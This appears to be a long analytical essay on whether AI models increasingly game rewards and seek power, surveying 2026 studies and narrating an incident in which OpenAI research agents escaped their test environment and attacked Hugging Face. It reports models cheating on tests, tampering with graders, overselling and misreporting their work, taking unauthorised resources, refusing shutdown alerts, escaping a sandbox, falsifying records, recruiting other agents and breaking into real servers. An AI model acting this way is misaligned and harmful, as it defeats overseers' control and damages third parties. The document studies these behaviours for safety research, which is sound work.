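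METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found a similarly high rate in another company's model. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, had an exploit rate of zero on Thaman's standard tasks. Nobody gave both models both tests, so we can't infer from these rates that Claude models became far more prone to cheating between the two versions.

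### Frequency, sophistication and harm

Arguments about whether reward hacking is "getting worse" often combine how frequently models cheat, how elaborate their methods are and how much damage they do, though one can increase while another decreases. A model that cheats once a month by breaking into another company's computers is more worrying than one that edits a test file every day.

Rogero's review for MIRI finds mixed evidence on whether proxy gaming is becoming more frequent. MIRI's leading figures expect AI to cause a catastrophe, so MIRI had every reason to report a rising trend if the evidence showed one. Rogero is more confident that proxy gaming is becoming more sophisticated, and traces a progression from simple exploits that algorithms found more or less by accident, through deliberate cheating, to coordinated cyberattacks. Rogero also finds that models often escalate when developers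 block an easier route. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed a task's hidden tests.

This progression seems real, but researchers have no common scale for measuring it. Newer models also work with more tools, for longer, on harder problems, so they have more room for elaborate cheating than an agent steering a boat in a video game. Zhong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving models the same tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a range of methods. GPT-5 created an object that a program would treat as equal to any piece of text, so contradictory tests could both pass. Claude models mostly just edited the tests, despite being told not to. But this kind of ingenuity is not confined to the newest models, since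 the older Sonnet 3.7 once added a hidden counter so that its program would give different answers to the same question.

Most cheating in benchmarks harms nobody. To learn what happens in ordinary use, the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). Some sessions came from the public collection SWE-chat and others from Transluce's own work. The paper covers *overselling*, in which the agent makes its work sound better to the user than it is, and *monitor evasion*, in which the agent weakens checks on its work without permission. An AI judge assessed each session, and a second AI model challenged every case the judge called severe.

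Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Even these rates overstate how often agents do serious harm, because a case could count as severe either for serious damage or for flagrant misconduct alone. In one flagrant case, an agent asked its user sixteen questions, and a faulty tool returned blank answers to all of them. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as settled decisions. The user noticed, and the damage was slight.

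Even at a rate of 2%, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a day would have 200 severe cases daily. Total harm can rise as people use agents more, even if each new model cheats less often. The study can't show whether more capable models behave worse, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. An average over ordinary sessions is also weak evidence about rare, extreme events such as the attack on Hugging Face.

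### Why the results disagree

The measurements point in different directions partly because researchers counted different things as gaming.

| Source | What counts as gaming | Do more capable models do it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing a test that contradicts the instructions | Generally yes, but newer Claude models did it less |
| Thaman | Taking a shortcut when honest work would succeed | No clear pattern |
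| Zhao and colleagues | Doing better on visible tests than on hidden ones | No, they do it less |
| Jain | Losing points once published answers are out of reach | Yes for Claude models, no for GPT models |
| METR | Exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods | The model with the highest rate was a recent one |

Task difficulty explains some of the remaining disagreement. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the same shortcuts available. All 13 models exploited them more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, although an increase that small could be chance. Zhong and colleagues, who used tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, instead found more cheating on those that had been easier in their original form. The two results are compatible because extra difficulty had different effects. In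 Thaman's tasks, honest work took more effort while the shortcut stayed as easy as before. In the impossible tasks, honest work could not succeed anyway, so difficulty mainly made it harder to understand the program well enough to cheat.

This means a new model can cheat less than its predecessor on every kind of task and still cheat more often overall. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an old model cheats on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and people give it only easy ones. A new model cheats on 4% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, but people trust it enough that half the tasks they give it are hard. The new model then cheats on 12% of its tasks, compared with 10% for the old one. This may be why Greenblatt saw more cheating from Opus 4.6.

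Exploit rates also vary with how models are trained. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples in its later training, had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is strong evidence of an association but doesn't isolate the cause. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher rates.

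Rogero reports a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave o3 different beliefs about what its users wanted and what its grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. Models can also exploit a proxy without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a system that learned from labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia. It relied partly on recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

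Some tests are easier to cheat on than others. When Thaman tightened his test by hiding the grader's files and checking each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. A low rate may therefore mean only that the model found no way to cheat, or that it expected to be caught. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is and whether partial success earns points. A measured rate depends on both the model and the test, so it will often be a poor guide to how the same model behaves on a different test.

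### What the three views can claim

The measurements give researchers who see danger without a sudden jump good evidence that gaming doesn't disappear as models improve. It persists in some of the most capable released systems, and a model that doesn't cheat on ordinary tasks may still cheat on harder ones. But the measurements don't show that cheating rises steadily with capability, and these researchers would also need to explain why Gao and colleagues found that model size made so little difference.

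Simple changes, such as telling a model to report a faulty test or hiding the grader's files, have greatly reduced cheating. The fall in exploit rates from 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to zero for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that better training helps too. But relying on correction assumes that faults will appear while the stakes are low and that fixes will keep working in stronger systems. The abrupt changes seen by Pan and colleagues weaken the first assumption, and the return of cheating on harder tasks weakens the second. A falling rate could also be misleading. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

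Sceptics are right that most of the recorded cheating did no damage and that some of it, especially in SpecBench, may be incompetence. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, which fits Thorstad's expectation that errors about goals will become rarer. The deliberate cheating of GPT-5.6 Sol fits it much less well, because a model that extracts a hidden answer file has not misunderstood the task. All these studies measure what agents do to pass a test or look successful, but not whether an agent would want to keep the access it gained once it had the score.

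## Whether current systems seek power or resources

An agent that cheats on a test takes something it shouldn't have in order to finish a job. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will also gather power that the job doesn't require. Researchers often support this prediction with a mathematical theorem, and in 2026 several teams tried to measure the behaviour directly.

### A theorem about keeping options open

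*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, standard mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent that maximises its long-run average reward can either stop immediately in a final state, A, or move to a hub from which it can reach one of three other final states, B, C and D. It stays permanently in whichever final state it reaches, so only that state's reward affects the long-run average. If the four rewards are assigned at random, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so the best state lies beyond the hub in three cases out of four.

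The count doesn't depend on the range of rewards. Some assignments make A the best state, such as 9 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. In any such assignment, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives three new assignments whose best state is beyond the hub. So for every assignment that favours stopping, three favour moving on.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state, roughly, as the average reward an optimal agent could get from that state across many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in A gets 0.5 on average, while an agent at the hub gets 0.75 because it can choose the best of three rewards. Moving to the hub is therefore power-seeking in their sense, although it doesn't have to harm or control anyone.

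To apply this to AI, let A be the state in which someone has switched the agent off. An agent that keeps running can reach many futures, so for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids A. This holds only if the agent is patient. An agent that cares only about its next step compares A with the hub, and the two are equally likely to have the higher reward. So the theorem gives less reason to fear the short-sighted score-seekers that Mallen describes, unless training makes them care about rewards further ahead.

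The theorem concerns optimal policies across a spread of possible rewards. Training produces a system that did well on past tasks, but that system may be far from optimal and may not pursue the reward at all. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, so Garfinkel's point about the plane's windows applies here. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines several such results and finds little support in them for fears of existential catastrophe. Accepting the theorem doesn't commit anyone to pessimism either, since Shah co-wrote it.

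### Why the agent's way of choosing matters

Turner has since argued against a stronger claim by other writers on AI safety. They hold that most plans for achieving something extremely hard would also harm people, whatever the AI carrying them out was like. One example is a plan to build a device to upload human minds. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) replies that nobody can predict which plan an AI will choose without assuming something about how it chooses. By "psychology" he means anything that affects the choice, including goals, habits and search methods.

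Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most effective plan for some task has a 95% chance of success but is dangerous, while the best safe plan has an 80% chance. This gap of 15 percentage points, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*, is a fact about the world. An AI that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose the dangerous one, while an AI that rejects dangerous plans will choose the safe one and fail somewhat more often. The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan had any chance of success.

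A commenter on the post compared the problem to a sliding door between two containers of gas. Shutting the door won't trap nearly all the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles look like that, even though a fast enough machine could in principle sort them. For the same reason, "most successful plans are dangerous" might be a good first guess about AI. The commenter thought it might equally be a bad one, and wanted better arguments than the mere possibility of exceptions. That request seems fair. Turner's point doesn't show that AI is safe, but it does mean the guess needs evidence about how real systems choose plans.

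In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give those outcomes a wider range of probabilities. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it keeps open everything the other does and something more. Survival is usually such an option, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

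But most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will probably choose. His proof uses two options, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table shows the average value of each option to two agents.

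| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so they prefer different kinds of power. This difference disappears when an agent can get absolute or nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, which would make its choices harder to predict.

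Current models are nowhere near absolute power, so Tarsney's theory makes its weakest predictions about the only systems people can test. Low rates of power-seeking today would be unsurprising under the theory, and would be little evidence of how a much stronger system would behave.

### Agents with room to take more

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether models take more power than their work requires. Each model administered a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and did ordinary jobs, such as creating an account for an auditor who could read certain files but not change them. A model that also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine would count as seeking power. Seven models each did a series of ten jobs ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Depending on the condition, the instructions included a threat to terminate the model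 if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither.

An AI judge found power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Two human annotators agreed with 40 of those judgements. After a statistical correction for the judge's errors, the rates ranged from zero for Grok-4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The threat of termination alone did not raise the rate. The judge flagged seven tasks (1%) under the threat and fourteen (2%) with neither addition. The drop could be due to chance, but a strong drive for self-preservation should have produced a rise.

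These figures could be too low. The annotators first checked 51 of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless and found no mistakes. They then checked more, again agreed with the judge, and assumed it was right about all 2,749. The first 51 checks alone would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%, several times the main reported figure. Azarm and colleagues had also told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator commands where this was standard practice. But the judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had instructed a model to acquire extra privileges, so it probably didn't miss blatant cases.

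The figures could also be too high, because some of the flagged behaviour looks more like confusion than power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly half of the flags. It could see the names of upcoming jobs and sometimes started them without instructions, guessing what they involved. In one run it finished a log summary, then invented a data-processing project and installed new software for it. Azarm and colleagues attributed much of this to hallucination.

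The clearest sign of self-preservation came from Claude Opus 4.6. When threatened with termination, it often checked its pass rate after finishing a job and went back to repair earlier failures, as an employee on probation might. In one run, it wrote "I'm at 69%" before trying to get above the threshold. But it always did the assigned job first, took no extra privileges and hid nothing.

### When the honest route is blocked

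SysAdmin measured what models take when they don't need it, and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the need. Each of its seven office tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking resources or keeping a system running against the rules. In one task, the agent has to stop a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can cut the service's costs and ask for more money, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

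Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 attempts. They took the shortcut in 86 attempts (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took it in none of their attempts.

| Version | Share of attempts using the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 1.9% |
| As baseline, but with critical stakes | 1.9% |
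| As baseline, but policy is vague | 6.7% |
| As baseline, but official route is blocked | 17.6% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, and it helps with the task | 8.1% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 0.5% |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, and telling the models that success was critical had no effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and found that the agent had usually tried the official route first. In most cases it had also opened the policy or another document setting out the limits before crossing them. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done, as when Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

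About a fifth of the 86 cases came from the two versions in which the policy allowed the shortcut, so they don't count as power-seeking in the sense of exceeding what the task permits. Those two versions still show what models do when nothing forbids them to take more. Models used the shortcut in 17 of 210 attempts when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't.

The agents also differed when they faced the same obstacle. The official route was blocked, and cutting costs still left the cloud service 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, took the 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. This is a small example of Turner's argument, since the two models had the same options and chose differently.

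Simple instructions also changed how often models took shortcuts. In a follow-up on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. Zhong and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-5 cheated much less when it could hand an impossible task back to a person.

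### How far the behaviour is strategic

If models seek power because it is useful, they should seek it more when they are likely to succeed and less when someone is watching. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, tested predictions like these at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one scenario, an assistant sorts a chief executive's messages and can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

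Järviniemi and colleagues then varied 12 features of each scenario independently. They called six of the features strategic, because these should matter to an agent working out how to achieve its goals. The strategic features included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, human review of its actions, and whether the bad action would succeed. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and general instructions about how to behave. The researchers tested 23 models and collected 628,653 samples.

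Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 features could explain, with most models between 30% and 70%. Their share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. More capable models responded more to a conflict of goals, but this may be harmless. The newest Claude models showed the largest effect in a scenario where a user asks for an email arguing against a purchase of computer chips. When their goals conflicted with the user's, they often asked for clarification instead of sending the email, even though time was short.

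Whether the bad action would achieve its purpose, the feature most directly relevant to instrumental convergence, made only a small difference to how often models took it. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the models respond more to striking elements of the story than to consequences.

That seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, where usefulness mattered a great deal. The results may differ because the models in *Instrumental Choices* could more easily tell what would work. For example, an agent could see that 500 credits would cover a shortfall of 500 credits. Järviniemi and colleagues say that their own cues about success were often subtle, and that they don't know whether the models picked up on them. Another possible explanation for both results is that models track what will finish a task much more closely than what would serve some wider aim.

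Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no bad behaviour in their first scenarios, so they changed them until some appeared. If a researcher adjusts a scenario that threatens the model until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected a version in which the rate happened to be high. To reduce this problem, the team tested each change on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They still say the work provides no direct evidence on whether instrumental convergence is true, because they had no explicit account of the models' beliefs or goals.

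A much cruder experiment shows how strongly instructions can affect the results. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 76 written scenarios involving behavior such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Hoscilowicz ended each prompt with a short passage telling the model either to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, or to be open and obey people who overrode it. An AI judge rated 81.69% of the 30-billion-parameter "Instruct" model's answers as power-seeking with the first passage and 2.82% with the second.

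Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence against the idea that more capable systems must become harder to control. Under the restraining passage, the larger Instruct model had a lower rate than the smaller one, 2.82% against 4.23%, but the difference is a single scenario. He also notes that anyone who can steer a model away from such behaviour can probably steer it towards it, which is a problem for models that anyone can download and modify. The test measured what models write in answer to a story, so it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real tools. It does show that a few sentences can change a model's power-seeking from rare to usual, so no single rate describes the model.

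### Refusing to stop

Shutdown is the classic test of instrumental convergence, because an agent can't finish any task once it is switched off. In the best-known experiment, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

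In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the result and traced it to ambiguous instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say this analysis indicates that ambiguity and sensitivity to prompt wording can explain much of the resistance to shutdown. A model told both to finish its problems and to allow shutdown has to decide which instruction comes first. If it chooses wrongly, it may still be trying to obey, and a clearer instruction should fix the problem.

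This explanation weakens the case for a survival drive, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. A person given two conflicting orders could ask which one matters more. Real instructions are often ambiguous, so an agent that resolves such a conflict by disabling its own off switch is hazardous whatever its reason.

*SysAdmin* contains a similar case that its headline figure leaves out. Azarm and colleagues gave each model a code, ALPHA-7, at the start of its work. They later sent a security alert with the code and an instruction to abandon the task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, saying that it could not verify the request, and once proposed a system of signed messages that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected between 60% and 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it, saying that they came from a user, not the system. It was right about the source, because the researchers had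 no way to send Claude models a system message mid-conversation.

The researchers' definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but they scored these refusals separately as resistance to changing goals. Counting them as power-seeking would raise the rate far above 1.82%. The reasons the models gave sound more like excessive caution about fraud than a wish to survive, and a careful human administrator might also hesitate over an unexpected order. Whatever the reason, a refusal is a problem for anyone who has to stop the system in an emergency.

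### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, object to how researchers interpret experiments like these. They compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Many scientists thought they were close to talking with another species.

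The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped so too, until he recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeated a plea for an orange, with no grammar. The evidence better fitted the duller explanation that Nim produced signs more or less at random until someone gave him what he wanted.

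Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that assumes human motives. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and then lied to him about being human. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. In an experiment where models blackmailed an employee, the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal.

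They offer a test for whether a result is alarming in itself or only because of the story around it. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody would consider it a threat to humanity. A conflict between finishing a set of problems and shutting down has the same form. To show that shutdown is special, a researcher would have to find that models resist it more than they resist other instructions that conflict with their task.

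Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the evidence for cheating. For example, they think it reasonable to say that OpenAI's o3 often hacks to avoid losing at chess, since it tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. They object to inferring hidden intentions from such behaviour, though they don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely.

Later researchers have answered mainly by changing their methods. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and say that the critique influenced their design. They defend searching for a scenario that makes a model misbehave as a way to show that its safeguards can fail, but agree that this reveals little about why the model misbehaved. *Instrumental Choices* has matched control conditions and relies mainly on automatic checks of what the agent did, so its results depend less on how people interpret the model's reasoning.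 These better-controlled studies have generally found low rates of misbehavior, which suggests that the critics were right to distrust the most dramatic demonstrations. But the rates aren't zero, and purely random errors would not produce the effect of usefulness in *Instrumental Choices*.

The critique is also weaker against some kinds of risk than others. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't show what he would do offstage. That is a good reason not to infer lasting ambitions from a role. But unlike an actor on stage, an agent that slips into the role of a saboteur while running a company's computers can do real damage.

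### Resources for a task and power across tasks

An agent might take credits because its present task needs them, or because they would be useful whatever it does next. Carlsmith's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on the second kind of behaviour, or on the first kind becoming so extreme that no limit holds. Researchers have repeatedly observed the first kind on a small scale, as in the budget transfers. The access that OpenAI's agents gained at Hugging Face is a far more serious example, if they gained it only to do well on a test.

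A team affiliated with Alibaba reported that an agent had mined cryptocurrency during training. This case seems closer to the second kind. An incident like this can show at most that an agent mined without instructions, not that it valued the money. Mining does fit the textbook description of instrumental convergence, since it turns computing power into money, which would help with almost any goal. But an agent might also start mining because its training data contained many examples of people doing so on rented machines, or because it was trying out commands at random. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the agent tried to keep or spend the proceeds, and whether it still mined when doing so earned nothing.

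*Instrumental Choices* makes roughly this comparison. An agent that valued resources in general would have a reason to take them even when its task didn't require them, especially if the rules allowed it. The models did so once in 210 attempts. One of the seven tasks also tempted agents to leave hidden notes for their own future sessions, which would outlast the job. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

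*SysAdmin* gave agents a better reason to think ahead, because they had ten jobs to do on the same machine and could see the list. Extra privileges gained on the first job would have been useful on the ninth. Yet the average score for increasing autonomy, which covers unnecessary privileges and back doors, was 0.27%.

These results count against a general tendency to seek power in the models tested, but the models had little to gain from power in these tests. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* had no lasting memory and no later work in which to use what they took. In *SysAdmin*, each job lasted at most 25 turns. Azarm and colleagues suggest running agents for days or weeks, so that control gained early has time to become useful. If companies also train models on projects of that length, as Greenblatt and Mallen expect, keeping access could become part of doing the task well. It would then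 be much harder to tell whether a model was keeping access for the task or because of a general tendency to seek power.

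## The Hugging Face attack and other breaches of 2026

Unlike the agents in *SysAdmin* and *Instrumental Choices*, the agents OpenAI tested in July 2026 ran in parallel by the tens of thousands, some for days, in an environment that turned out not to be sealed. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, this was the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack.

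Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of three outside researchers.

### Two months of warnings

In May 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Most of the training environments kept agents apart, and many had no internet access. But the agents could all install software from a shared internal package store called Artifactory. On May 12, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach for its task left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly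 by using the message board.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store during a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as the main missed warning.

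The agents kept going until their traffic knocked the store offline late on July 4. Responders discovered only then that agents had taken administrator control of it. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and switched to a rebuilt copy of the store, which also erased the messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7. But the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The repair therefore fixed a security hole but didn't change the agents' habit of looking for them. Shortly after midnight on July 8 (UTC), agents were back on the internet by another route.

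### From a request for help to an attack

Each agent in the new ExploitGym runs had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, using one specified weakness. The instructions ruled out other methods. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

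Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes about 95% of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

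Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Most did not simply submit it. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to deceive the grader. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the record of their work would give them away.

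No such grader existed. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed on the first night with what they already had. Everything they did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, did nothing to raise their scores.

One agent with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. The agents tried to replace the impossible targets with easier ones, falsify the records of their work and tamper with the grading. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that its score was already lost and that its sacrifice could save hundreds of others. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of a command or its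 result. All of these falsifications appeared to be small tests.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents targeted the site because it might hold records of earlier attempts at similar tasks, which could show how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next day, it obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon, one agent ran its own commands on the servers. In total, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

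In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several parts. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them before their budgets ran out. There is no sign that anyone stopped the coordinators on purpose. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, after the attack had lost most of its force.

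### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alarm alerted OpenAI's staff to strange activity on its research systems, which agents were now attacking. While investigating, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The two companies compared evidence on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. The disclosure came nine days after the first breach of Hugging Face's servers and ten weeks after the first note in the package store.

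OpenAI might have caught the agents sooner with its AI monitors, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The monitors read its models' written reasoning during much of their training and most of the company's internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so the monitors it had in early July might have done worse.

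### How far to trust the investigation

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Cotra and Greenblatt had argued for years that AI systems might behave like this, so they knew what to look for but may also have been more inclined than others to find it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

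OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, and it let the investigators quote at most thirty passages of reasoning verbatim. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when it made some editorial decisions, but it stands by its findings.

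A more serious weakness is that AI did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so the investigators delegated much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, when an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR fears that Sol's summaries were too charitable about deception, or made the agents' teamwork look more impressive than it was. METR found no specific case of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. The counts of messages and the sequence of events are therefore more reliable than the claims about motives.

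The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period.

### Breaches elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests were misconfigured. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of its cyber tests. METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

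The other cases make it harder to blame one company's training for the whole problem. But they all come from security tests, in which developers ask a model to break into something, and a model given this job may be more willing than usual to attack anything in its way. The earlier events at OpenAI, however, began with more ordinary work. On May 8, an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet could not open the linked documents, so it tried to break into the package store to get them. The note of May 12 came from an agent that needed a protein database.

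### How close this came to a takeover

Cotra thinks the attack went more than halfway from earlier reward hacks to an AI takeover. Unlike the models of 2022, these agents worked out what they thought a grader would look for and tried to control the evidence it saw, much as her imaginary model Alex does. They usually recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One admitted this but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

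The scale of the cooperation also favours her reading. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Most of those agents had already gone looking for a way to cheat, so the figure may not hold for agents in general. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be only 3.5% of them. But a low average rate is not very reassuring when the few agents that misbehave can find one another and recruit new arrivals.

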